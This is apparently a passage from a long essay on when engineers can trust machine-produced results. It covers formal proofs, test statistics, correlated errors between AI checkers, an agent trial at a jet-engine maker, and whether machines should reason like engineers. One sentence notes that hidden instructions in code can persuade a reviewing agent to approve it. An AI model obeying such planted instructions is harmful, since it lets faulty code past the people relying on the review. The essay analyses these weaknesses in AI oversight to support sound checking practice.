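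The paper attributes this to habit under a growing workload. The proposed changes hadn't become smaller, so easier reviews don't obviously explain it. But the reviewers may also have learned, correctly, which changes they could approve quickly. We can't distinguish these possibilities using approval rates without also counting the faults that reviewers missed.

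## Trusting a result without following the route

Even careful reviewers miss some faults. Other checks depend less on anyone's attention because they examine the result itself, whoever or whatever produced it. A formal proof establishes more than tests do, because it covers every case its statement describes rather than only the conditions somebody tried.

### A proof too long to read

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days, with only occasional high-level instructions from a researcher. They used Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The proof is 13 million lines long and would take about five months to read nonstop at one line a second.

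Nobody has to read the proof, because a program at the core of Lean, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. The check doesn't depend on how the agents found the steps. Their early attempts failed when they lost track of the project, yet about 7% of the finished proof, excluding boilerplate, comes from those attempts. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second proof, which 1,000 agents wrote in 28.7 hours. They started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 proved results from the first project, but no researcher directed them. Their proof is one-seventh as long as the first.

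People took longer to check the original proof. Andrew Wiles presented it in June 1993, and two months into the review, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap that took him about a year to repair.

Formally checking a proof can't establish that the statement it proves is the intended one. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom set AI models 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model could produce a worthless proof by proving a theorem that merely resembles the conjecture, redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true, or assuming the conclusion as an axiom. To guard against this, a program called Comparator checks the statement and every definition it depends on against a trusted copy, and allows only Lean's three standard axioms. Anthropic made a similar comparison for Fermat's Last Theorem, using the statement in Lean's main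 community library.

A person still has to decide that the trusted copy is right. In November 2025, an AI system called Aristotle proved Erdős's problem 124 in Lean. In the discussion thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm the formal statement before everyone got excited. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao explaining that Erdős had left a key hypothesis out of his own statement of the problem, and that without it the problem follows from a known result. Aristotle's proof was valid, but it solved an easier problem than people thought.

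Engineers can make the same mistake. Suppose someone proves that the stress in the bracket's arm stays below 250 megapascals for every load up to 200 newtons. The proof covers infinitely many loads, but it doesn't cover the bolts or a visitor leaning on the box. It also assumes an ideal steel bar, so it can't rule out a bad weld.

### Hard to find, easy to check

Sometimes a short calculation is enough to trust a result. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near a point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first.

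In July 2026, mathematicians working with Claude Fable found a map that breaks this rule. It takes three numbers, x, y and z, and returns these three:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). The map has no inverse, because that output could have come from any of the three. Anyone can check these outputs by substitution. For the second input, the last formula gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0.

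In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, Tao calls this an extremely quick verification and thinks brute force was highly unlikely to find the map. For a map of this degree, the determinant could have 1,299 coefficients besides the constant, and all of them must be zero. The map's three polynomials have at most 120 coefficients each, so there are only 360 to adjust.

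*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) independently confirmed the result in Isabelle, another proof-checking system, and extended it to every higher dimension. The two-dimensional case remains open. Mathematicians have since worked out a geometric explanation of the map, though Tao still has no completely satisfying reason for one step. They didn't need the explanation to accept the counterexample, but it may help them find others.

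Few problems allow a check like this. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most open problems in mathematics ask for a general proof, not an object that a computer can test. Checking a proposed object also can't show that no such object exists. The checking programs can be faulty too. In July 2026, another benchmark dropped two problems because its checkers might not have recognized correct solutions reliably enough. In the bracket example, an engineer can check the stress in a given bar by substituting its dimensions into a formula, but can't use a formula to confirm that a flat arm was a sensible choice.

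### What 300 passes are worth

Most engineering results get neither a proof nor a decisive calculation, so engineers test them. Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of its jobs, and the tests are independent random samples of those jobs. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, a clean run would be surprising, and a statistician can rule out that failure rate with 95% confidence. The highest rate still in play is the one for which

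(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, if a system passes 300 tests without a failure, its failure rate is probably no higher than 1%. An engineer needs 30,000 tests without a failure to support a limit of 0.01%. A single failure among 300 tests raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

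The approximation is poor for short runs; the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) uses the exact version to compare tests of AI agents with the standards aerospace engineers apply to materials. An agent needs 29 straight passes to support a success rate of at least 90%, and 299 to support 99%.

This depends on the tests being independent samples of the real work. If an engineer runs 30 drawings ten times each, and the model's errors recur on the same drawings, the 300 passes provide little more evidence than 30 passes would. The limit on the error rate is then nearer 10% than 1%.

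The rule also fails when conditions change. A program that is always right about steel brackets but wrong about 40% of carbon-fibre ones would pass 300 tests on steel. If one order in ten were for carbon fibre, it would fail on 4% of jobs, four times the limit the tests seemed to establish. Thompson's tone detector had the same weakness.

Tuning a machine to its tests can make the result meaningless. Suppose a search generates 1,000 programs that each fail on 2% of jobs. Each has a 0.23% chance of passing 300 tests (0.98³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0023), so about two will pass by luck, and the search will keep those two. The engineer will see 300 passes and conclude that the failure rate is below 1%. Tests that weren't used in the search would give an unbiased estimate. For a language model, the developer must also not have used those tests in training.

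### A second opinion that can fail differently

A second checker helps only to the extent that it catches faults the first one misses. Suppose each misses 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, 1% of faults get past both, but if the second checker misses half of the faults that the first one missed, 5% do.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a general formula for this. If the checkers miss fractions p₁ and p₂ of the faults, and r is the correlation between their misses, then

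share missed by both = p₁p₂ + r √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors, the share they both miss is 0.01 + 0.09r, where r is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of about 0.44 therefore lets 5% of errors through. The share can never exceed the miss rate of the better checker.

Software engineers once hoped that separate teams writing the same program would make independent mistakes, so that the versions could vote on the right answer. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986. As Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) recount in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 27 students at two universities worked from the same specification without communicating. Each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 tests before it was run on a million random ones. The programs failed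 on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few kinds of mistake, mostly in the geometry, accounted for most of these shared failures.

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, of which 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. At least two programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. They traced most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which all the agents had received.

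Voting still reduced failures. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs, while a majority vote among three programs failed on 131. More than two-thirds of the possible trios never failed. But the benefit was far smaller than it would have been if the programs had failed independently. In that case, with an average failure rate of 0.0387%, the average trio would have failed on less than one input in a million.

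Voting among programs also brought only a limited gain on ordinary programming exercises. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, the vote achieved less than 30% of that possible improvement. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of programming languages or prompts.

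Different language models make similar mistakes outside programming too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more alike when the models come from the same developer or are more accurate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. GPT-4o is now old, but because more accurate models had more similar errors in the 2025 paper, there is little reason to expect better models to make more varied mistakes.

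Many firms would respond by choosing a checker from a different developer. Gorbett and colleagues tested this approach with 15 open-weight models from five families, using two methods to read the models' verdicts on whether simple claims were true from their internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other method, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

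The formula shows why the benefit is so small. For two checkers that each miss 10% of faults, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both miss from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and halving one checker's miss rate reduces it to about 2.9%. A more accurate checker can therefore help more than an equally accurate one from another developer.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. An engineer can ask both models whether 61 is smaller than 72, and separately whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models answer yes to both questions, both are wrong about one of them. This method catches only contradictions, so if both models consistently say that 61 is larger, they will appear to agree on the truth.

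It is easier to get an independent check by using a different kind of check than by adding another model. Two models that review the bracket's stress calculation may both ignore the top bolt, because both work from a description that mentions only the arm. Hanging 60 kilograms from a prototype doesn't depend on that description. For the same reason, measurements of the finished Princeton radio chips were good evidence that the emulators used to design them hadn't gone wrong.

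### Does the machine have to be right for the right reason?

Philosophers disagree about whether checks like these can justify a belief when nobody can follow the process behind it. Paul Humphreys argued in 2009 that computer simulations are often "epistemically opaque" to the people who use them, meaning that those people don't know every element of the process that bears on whether its result is justified. He called a process essentially opaque if the limits of the human mind make it impossible for them to know every such element. Someone can understand each rule in a simulation and still be unable to follow billions of steps.

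In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek accept that simulations are opaque but deny that this rules out justified belief in the results. They apply reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On this view, people can justifiably trust their eyesight without knowing how the visual cortex works. To show that a simulation is reliable, Durán and Formanek look to validation against the world, agreement between different models, the simulation's history of successes and failures, and expert judgement.

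Judging a program by its record fits how engineers use much of their software, and it works when the new job resembles past ones. Deciding whether a job is similar enough is the hard part. A program with an excellent record on brackets may have no record on carbon-fibre ones. An engineer who understood why the program succeeded could better judge whether it will succeed on the new job, but an opaque process doesn't provide that understanding.

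Researchers in Quanta Magazine disagree in a similar way about reasoning models. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, wants "the right answer for the right reason", including in fields where people can't verify the answer. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI finds it more productive to discuss what models can do than to discount their results because of how they got them. Mitchell accepts that how much the reason matters depends on the use. Her example is AlphaFold, Google's tool for predicting protein structures, which seems to work although nobody knows what statistical associations it relies on.

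Bubeck's view holds for Fermat's Last Theorem and the Jacobian counterexample, because checking the result is enough even if it came from a lucky guess. Mitchell's view holds when people rely on a machine beyond the cases they have checked. A model that sized 300 brackets correctly by remembering common thicknesses may fail on an unusual load, whereas one that used the bending formula probably won't. Testing won't distinguish the two models unless it includes unusual loads.

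### An agent at a jet-engine manufacturer

The Swedish engines division of GKN Aerospace, which makes jet-engine parts, has tried letting a language model choose the steps while established software does most of the calculation. Pradas-Gómez, who works there, and colleagues call the approach DUCTILE. An agent reads the company's written procedure, inspects the data, proposes a plan and writes short scripts that run the company's own verified tools. Engineers review the plan and the output and remain responsible for both.

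The trial concerned the structure at the rear of an engine's turbine. A neighbouring part had changed, so the engine's manufacturer supplied new loads, and the engineers had to prepare them for a strength analysis. The new data differed from the old in four ways:

- They came in a different file format.
- They used imperial units instead of metric ones.
- Some points on the structure had new names.
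- A separate instruction said to multiply all the forces in one direction by 1.04.

An ordinary script would have stopped at the new file format. The units and the correction factor were more dangerous, because the analysis could still run and give wrong answers. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so treating pounds as newtons would make the loads appear to be less than a quarter of their true size.

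The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, found all four differences. One engineer approved its seven-step plan, let it finish, and then inspected the script and files. Another, who was new to agents, asked for one step at a time and checked each result. Both engineers got identical output.

The researchers then ran the agent ten more times on the same task, and an expert confirmed that every run was correct. By the exact version of the rule of three, ten passes are still compatible with a failure rate of almost 26% on this task, and they provide no direct evidence about other tasks. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues recommend at least ten runs of each test case before a firm starts using an agent, and more for critical work, but they don't treat ten passes as a substitute for supervision.

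Verified tools also don't remove every risk. The agent's own script converted the units and applied the factor of 1.04. If it had converted them wrongly, the company's software would have processed the wrong loads without raising an error. An engineer therefore needs to check what goes into the tools, and can do so here by reading the script.

The trial also exposed gaps in the company's written procedures. Experienced engineers had been filling these gaps from habit, so the team had to write the missing steps down for the agent.

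### What aviation guidance asks for

In a 2024 concept paper on machine-learning applications, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers for evidence that their training data and methods suit the intended use, and for explanations that suit the people involved. The paper is non-binding guidance.

Pradas-Gómez and colleagues combined EASA's guidance with a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC to draw up requirements for an agent that supports engineering analysis. Engineers and auditors must be able to inspect the agent's prompts, plans and tool calls. The firm must record the versions of the model and tools, and link every output to the step that produced it. Any change to the model, prompts, tools or procedures requires retesting. Engineers must also review the plans and sign off the results, a requirement the researchers base on EASA's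 guidance alone.

An agent can meet all of these requirements without its model thinking like an engineer. It has to leave a record that lets an engineer reconstruct what it did, and a log can provide that even if the model's stated reasoning is unfaithful. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues still expect resistance to using agents in certification work, where automation has traditionally had to give the same output every time.

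### Replacing the human reviewer

Software teams outside regulated industries have more freedom. In *The End of Code Review* (2026), Monperrus argues that coding agents can now take over most code review. Developers at large organizations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours reviewing code, and studies at Microsoft found that reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements and seldom on deep logical errors. Monperrus expects human review of AI-written code to be even worse, because reviewers with a growing queue have no time to scrutinize code that looks right and passes its tests, so they approve it out of habit.

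He proposes that independent agents review every change and call in a person when they are unsure or the risk is high. People would still approve unusual architecture and any code that the law requires a named person to answer for.

Monperrus's criticism of human review is stronger than his case for replacing it. He presents no new data, and evidence that people miss deep errors doesn't show that agents find them. He relies partly on high SWE-bench scores, but the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the benchmark's tests.

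Monperrus himself discusses several objections. An agent may silently approve a fault that a person would at least have questioned, and an attacker can hide instructions in code that persuade an agent to approve it. His main remedy for missed faults is to require agreement between several agents, perhaps using different models. This helps less if the agents make the same mistakes, as they did in the experiment Monperrus ran with Ron and Baudry. Security scanners, new tests and trial releases to a few users would provide a more independent check than another model reading the same code.

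His proposal is most convincing for routine changes that a team can test well and undo quickly. If a faulty update disrupts a website for ten minutes, the team can learn of the fault from its users, but it can't do that with software that controls a brake.

### Setting trust for a task

How much to trust a machine's result depends on the task, the cost of an error and the checks available. An engineer can work through these in order:

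1. Write down what the result has to do and the conditions it has to work in, including anything an experienced colleague would take for granted. Ask someone else to look for what is missing, since every later check depends on this list.
2. Estimate the cost of an undetected error, and find out whether anyone could reverse it.
3. Choose the strongest check the job allows. Use a proof or direct calculation where one exists, and otherwise fresh tests that sample the real conditions.
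4. Use the number of independent tests to set a limit on the failure rate, and treat any kind of job the tests left out as unknown.
5. If the remaining risk is too high, add a check that works in a different way, such as a measurement after a simulation.
6. Decide who signs off the result, keep a record of failures, and repeat the tests whenever the model, tools or conditions change.

A calculation can help with the fifth step. If a result is faulty with probability p, a fault costs L, and an extra check catches a share d of faults, the check saves p × d × L on average. Suppose a faulty bracket costs $50,000, and a $100 inspection catches 90% of faults. After 300 clean tests, p could be as high as 1%, so the inspection could save up to $450 per bracket and is worth doing. After 30,000 clean tests, it would save at most $4.50. But if the bracket hangs over a walkway, a firm may have to inspect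 it even when the inspection costs more than it saves.

The answers can differ widely even within one firm:

| Task | Cost of an undetected error | Available check | Reasonable reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming variables in a script | A few minutes' work | Existing tests | Accept if the tests pass |
| Sizing the bracket's arm | An injury | Repeat the calculation, then load a prototype | Accept after both checks, however the machine chose the size |
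| Designing a pixelated antenna | A wasted production run | Full simulation, then measurement | Accept for the conditions measured |
| Designing a new type of bridge | Many deaths | Simulations and tests of parts, but no full-scale test to failure | Accept only if engineers can follow and check the design part by part |

No affordable test of the bridge covers everything that could go wrong, and the simulations may share a mistaken assumption about the loads. The engineers have to judge whether what they know about other bridges applies to this one, and to do that they need to understand how the design is supposed to work. They can learn this from the design and its calculations, even if the machine arrived at the design some other way.

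## Should machines be made to reason as engineers do?

Convergence means that machines come to use the heuristics and problem-solving steps of human engineers, either on their own or because developers train them to. Engineers would need to follow the design of a new type of bridge part by part, which would be easier if the machine that designed it had worked the way they do. If convergence will happen on its own, nobody has to decide whether it is worth paying for.

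### Will it happen anyway?

Language models learn from human writing, so they already use much of what engineers have developed. The agent in *TACS-RF* assembled its transmitter from blocks that radio engineers know, and the models in *IdeaTaste* chose the same tasks and methods as human researchers. The same physics also applies to designs by machines and people. With a stress limit of 125 megapascals, a search for the lightest steel rod finds the same cross-sectional area as an engineer, 80 square millimetres. But the engineer divides a force by a stress, while the search may try thousands of areas.

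*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that neural networks are becoming more alike in how they represent their inputs. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation, and similar inputs usually get similar lists. The paper gives three reasons why different networks should end up with similar representations. A network that does many tasks needs a representation that suits all of them, and few do. Larger networks are more likely to find the best one. Networks also tend to settle on simple solutions, which makes unusual ones less likely. For example, the researchers got roughly the same arrangement of colours from words that occur together in text as from colours that occur together in pictures, and it resembled human perception.

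To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers take 1,024 pictures, each paired with a text. For each picture, they find the ten others with the nearest representations in the vision model. They do the same for its text in the language model and count how many of the ten match. Two unrelated models would share about 1% of these neighbours by chance (10/1,023). The alignment Huh and colleagues found reached only 0.16 out of 1, or between one and two of the ten neighbours on average. They leave open whether this is strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

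Other evidence for the hypothesis has since weakened. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that common measures of similarity rise with a model's size even when the representations are unrelated. Larger models represent each input as a longer list of numbers, which produces more accidental agreement. Deeper models also have more layers, so researchers who compare every pair of layers and report the best match are more likely to find one by chance.

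To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that the texts no longer belonged to the pictures, and found the score τ that only about 5% of shuffles exceed. If s is the original score, the corrected one is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. For example, a score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.45 shrinks to 0.09. Across 204 pairs of older models, measures of overall structure mostly lost their link with how capable the language model was. For one widely used measure, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45, whereas for the count of shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. More capable models therefore seem to agree more about which things are alike, but not about how far apart they are.

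Even if two systems used the same representations, that would reveal little about the steps they take. Marr's middle level covers both the representation and the procedure. The child and the doubling machine that multiplied 23 by 14 could both write their numbers in decimal and still take different steps. Huh and colleagues also limit their argument to systems that do many tasks well, and accept that special-purpose ones may find shortcuts. The search that designed the Princeton antennas is special-purpose. Huh and colleagues add that AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could make models more human-like even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

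### Heuristics as answers to human limits

Machines also lack some of the limits on human reasoning. People can hold only a few things in mind and struggle to follow several at once, while the Princeton emulator scores about 4,000 antenna patterns in less than a second. If engineers use heuristics because of these limits, a machine without them doesn't need the same heuristics.

In *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing*, Ramadan, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea using an H-shaped maze. A ball enters the crossbar, goes left or right, then turns up or down towards one of four exits. People can't see the ball inside the maze, but they hear a click when it enters the crossbar, when it reaches an upright and when it exits. They can see how long each arm is and how fast the ball approaches, so they can work out the exit from the two gaps between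 clicks.

Suppose the ball takes 0.5 seconds to cross the left arm of the crossbar and 0.75 to cross the right. Each upright on the left takes 0.625 seconds, while the two on the right take 0.375 and 0.875. A participant judges the gaps to be 0.6 and 0.85 seconds. The first gap is slightly closer to the left arm's time, but the second is close to the time for one of the right uprights and far from the time for either left one.

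Someone who weighs all four exits together will choose that exit on the right, while someone who settles on the left after the second click and sticks to it will probably be wrong. A person can also settle on the left, notice that the second gap doesn't fit, and go back to consider the right. This is called counterfactual reasoning, and it works only if the person remembers the first gap accurately. In MIT's *How the brain solves complicated problems* (2025), Mehrdad Jazayeri, the study's senior author, compares following all four paths to "having four conversations at a time".

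The 47 people in the main analysis behaved most like someone who sometimes goes back. Ramadan and colleagues then trained small neural networks on the same task. The networks had timing errors similar to people's, and the researchers imposed further limits in different combinations.

| Further limits on the network | Strategy its choices resembled most |
|---|---|
| None | Weighing all four exits together |
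| Has to attend to one side at a time | Choosing a side and sticking to it |
| One side at a time, but trained to pick the exit that best fits its own noisy timings | Weighing all four exits together |
| The same, with memory that gets worse each time it goes back | Choosing a side and sometimes going back, as people do |

The network also needed a moderate amount of memory noise to behave like a person. With very little noise, its choices were indistinguishable from the best strategy, and with a lot, it rarely went back.

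Part of this result was built in, because the limit on attention forces the network to choose in stages, as the researchers acknowledge. The effect of memory noise is more informative, because the researchers didn't specify how often the network should go back. The evidence that people adjust to their own memory is modest. In another experiment, people with better recall were more likely to ask to see a hidden half of the maze when it contained the right exit, but recall accounted for less than a fifth of the variation. The maze task is also far simpler than engineering.

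Other researchers explain human planning in a similar way. In *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues start from the fact that people can't consider every action and its outcomes. In *Decompose, Deduce, and Dispose*, Cheyette, Chen and colleagues propose that people use what they know about the limits of their own memory to choose which part of a problem to work on.

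Some engineering heuristics, such as modularity and satisficing, make up for engineers' limited time and ability to calculate. A machine that can test a tangled circuit as easily as a tidy one has less need for either. But the bracket's safety factor covers bad welds and visitors who lean on the box, which a faster designer can't rule out. Other habits, such as drawing a plate that someone can replace without changing the arm, help colleagues. A machine that drops a heuristic because it doesn't share the human limit behind it may also lose one of these other benefits.

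Language models have limits of their own, which may lead them to reason partly as engineers do. A model often has to write down an intermediate figure and continue from there. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem lost track of the project in their early attempts. Machines will therefore probably keep dividing large jobs into parts, but the best places to divide a job depend on the machine's limits and may not suit a human reader.

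### Reasons to build it in

If machines only partly converge on engineers' reasoning, developers would have to train them the rest of the way. Doing so would make their errors more predictable. Reviewers could look for mistakes they already know, and could safely assume that a machine that designs suspension bridges can also size a bracket. But people can also learn to predict errors that humans wouldn't make. Workers in the assembly-line game learned to predict when Marvin would fail if a single rule described the failures, and people know what a calculator can't do. Developers could therefore get much of the same benefit by making errors follow simple rules that stay the same from one version to the next.

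Colleagues also have to repair and extend a design after its designer has moved on. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, report that agents' fixes on a standard set of bugs are consistently longer than the reference fixes, despite high success rates. The next programmer therefore has more to read. However, a maintainer needs a tidy design and the reasons for its main features, and a machine can provide both without reasoning as an engineer does. A search can favour standard parts, and an agent can reorganize code into modules once it works. If the notes give the pull on the bracket's top bolt, a colleague can see why the bolts are 100 millimetres apart, even if the machine found that spacing by trial and error.

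A third argument is that engineers who have to sign for a design they can't follow may take the blame for a fault they had no real chance of finding. The engineers who approved the changed rods at the Hyatt Regency could easily have found the doubled load, so it is fair to hold them responsible. But a machine that reasoned like an engineer still couldn't answer for the design in court. The engineer who signs needs a fair chance to find the fault, and they can calculate the load on a rod from the drawing, whoever or whatever drew it.

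A machine that reasons like a person might also learn from fewer examples. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake and colleagues argued that people learn from much less data than neural networks do, partly because they already have an intuitive grasp of physics and think in terms of causes. In *Teaching Ai to Design From Humans*, Boozarjomehry and Thekinen write that novice designers can solve some design tasks after exploring a few hundred designs, whereas advanced methods that learn by trial and reward need millions. If each design takes a one-minute simulation, 300 designs take five hours and a million take almost two years.

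Boozarjomehry and Thekinen trained an agent to copy decisions people made in a controlled experiment, and it reached a design after exploring relatively few options. Two other methods predicted those decisions more accurately, so the agent didn't need to be the most accurate copy to work quickly. The comparison with novices also leaves out the novices' years of handling physical objects before the experiment. Engineers can run fewer simulations without copying anyone's decisions, as Zolkov and colleagues did by searching compressed layouts.

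### Agents trained on students' trusses

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Penn State have used truss design to test what machines gain from copying human designers. A truss is a frame of straight bars joined at their ends, like the sides of many railway bridges. In an earlier study, 16 teams of three mechanical engineering students designed trusses on a computer, using nine operations such as adding a joint or thickening a bar. The screen showed each truss's mass and its factor of safety, which is its strength divided by the strength the load requires. The students had to make the truss as light as possible while keeping the factor above 1.

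*Learning to design from humans* (Raina, McComb and Cagan, 2019) used 12,850 intermediate designs, stored as images. One neural network compresses each image into a short list of numbers and can turn such a list back into an image. A second network predicts the list for the next design. The predicted image shows where to add or remove material, and a program chooses an operation that would produce a similar image. The agent learned to produce trusses strong enough for the load, although it received no information about loads, goals or scores during training.

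This agent could predict only one step at a time. Puentes, Raina and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling a Strategic Human Engineering Design Process*, therefore added five general heuristics: make the design more complex, make it simpler, enlarge it, shrink it, or standardize it. Making the design more complex, for example, meant adding joints and bars to connect them. A program matched the agent's suggested operations to the most similar heuristic, then followed that heuristic for 3, 5, 7 or 10 operations before choosing again.

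The researchers ran as many agent teams as there were student teams, and made them the same size. Each agent started from a random design and made 250 changes, the average for the human teams. From time to time, the agents shared their designs and continued from the best one.

- The guided agents' trusses had about twice the students' factor of safety, and about 50% more than the unguided agents' trusses.
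- Unguided agents needed more than 150 changes on average to produce a truss that was strong enough. Guided agents needed about half as many, but students were faster still.
- Guided agents achieved a better ratio of strength to weight than either students or unguided agents.
- Following a heuristic for five changes worked best.

The comparison with students is less impressive than it sounds, because the students were not trying to maximize the ratio of strength to weight. A truss with a factor of safety of 1.05 and a mass of 100 kilograms scores 0.0105 on that ratio. One with a factor of 2.1 and a mass of 180 kilograms scores higher, at 0.0117, despite being 80% heavier. Under the students' instructions, the lighter truss is better. Puentes and colleagues note that students tended to reach the required strength early and then improve the design. The guided agents may have kept adding or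 thickening bars for longer than necessary because they were following a heuristic.

The gain over unguided agents is more relevant, but it may come from persistence as much as from human knowledge. The researchers didn't test agents that stuck to an arbitrary type of change for five steps. The agents also relied on more than imitation, because a team needs a score to pick its best design. We also can't tell from students' designs how much an agent would learn from experienced engineers.

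Several of the same researchers later combined imitation with search. The agent in *Goal-Directed Design Agents*, by Raina, Puentes and colleagues, looks one step ahead and also draws on what it learned from people.

### Reasons to leave the machine alone

In 2022, members of the group went further and did without human designs. Learning from earlier designs restricts a machine to problems that people have already solved and biases it towards existing solutions, according to Raina, Cagan and McComb (2022), in *Learning to design without prior data*. Their new agent begins with a randomly initialized neural network and explores a tree of possible designs. To decide which branch to explore next, it adds a bonus for branches it has rarely tried. Leaving out a correction for simulations that are still running, it picks the branch with the highest value of

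V + β √( 2 ln N / n )

where V is the best result expected from the branch, n is how often the agent has visited it, N is how often it has visited the point where the branches divide, and β sets how much exploring matters. Suppose β is 1 and N is 60. A branch with a value of 0.8 and 50 visits scores 1.20, while one with a value of 0.6 and 10 visits scores 1.50, so the agent tries the less promising branch. The neural network then learns from the designs this search produces.

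Raina and colleagues report that the agent found good strategies for both trusses and circuit routing, and could use them on new versions of each problem without retraining. But people had supplied the list of possible operations and the physical model used to score the results.

A machine that copies people can also pick up their fixations. One trained on past coffee cups will tend to produce similar cups, with the same flaws. But imitation need not limit final performance if it is only the start of training. Language models begin with human text, and developers then typically reward correct answers however a model reaches them. Mathematicians working with one such model found the map that disproved the Jacobian conjecture, after people had failed to find it on their own. Machines that learn nothing from people can get stuck too, as Thompson's search did until he changed the scoring rule.

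Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and reward, made a broader argument in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, based on the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers in these fields repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods based on search and learning eventually did much better because they could use ever cheaper computing power. If engineering follows the same pattern, heuristics that developers build into machines today will later hold them back.

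Unlike most engineering problems, though, chess and Go have fixed rules and an exact definition of winning. With more computing power, a machine would find the rod with no safety margin sooner, but it wouldn't add the margin. Sutton's argument is also mainly about knowledge that researchers build in by hand. Language models pick up human methods through general learning from text, so developers can follow his advice and still get machines that share some of engineers' habits.

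A machine that reasons differently may also catch what people miss. In *Humanity's First Exam*, people were weakest at mathematics and rule-following, while models were weakest at pictures. An engineer who reads the drawing and a model that checks the arithmetic could therefore cover some of each other's weaknesses. Training the model to make human mistakes would remove this benefit.

A machine that reasons differently from an engineer is a useful check only if someone can settle their disagreements. An engineer can quickly check a warning that the top bolt will carry 1,800 newtons. If the machine reports only that the bracket is unsafe, the engineer has to redo the analysis or ignore the warning. Different reasoning also doesn't guarantee different mistakes. Coding agents built on different models made many of the same mistakes on the missile-interceptor task.

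### Shared requirements and a free route

There is a middle position between training machines to think like engineers and accepting whatever they produce. People and machines share the things they have to exchange, but the machine chooses its own route. For the bracket, they would agree on the following:

- **Goal:** hold a 20-kilogram box on the wall and let someone remove it for servicing.
- **Limits:** a safety factor of three for the arm and every fixing.
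- **Units:** newtons and millimetres.
- **Interfaces:** the positions of the holes in the wall and of the points where the box attaches.
- **Intermediate results:** the bending moment at the wall, the largest stress in the arm and the pull on each bolt.

The machine could then use the bending formula, recall similar brackets or test a thousand random shapes. A reviewer would recalculate the listed figures from the drawing. *Large Language Model Agent as a Mechanical Designer* (2024) similarly gives a language-model agent truss problems with stated limits, such as a maximum stress, and reports that the agent's success depends heavily on how precisely people write the instructions.

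Wang and colleagues propose three measures of whether such an arrangement works for coding agents: how closely the agent's understanding of the task matches what the user meant, how well the agent responds when the user steps in while a choice is still open, and how often a person judges the output correctly. A reviewer who approves 76 of 80 right answers and rejects 12 of 20 wrong ones would score 88% on the last measure, only eight points more than a reviewer who approved everything without looking.

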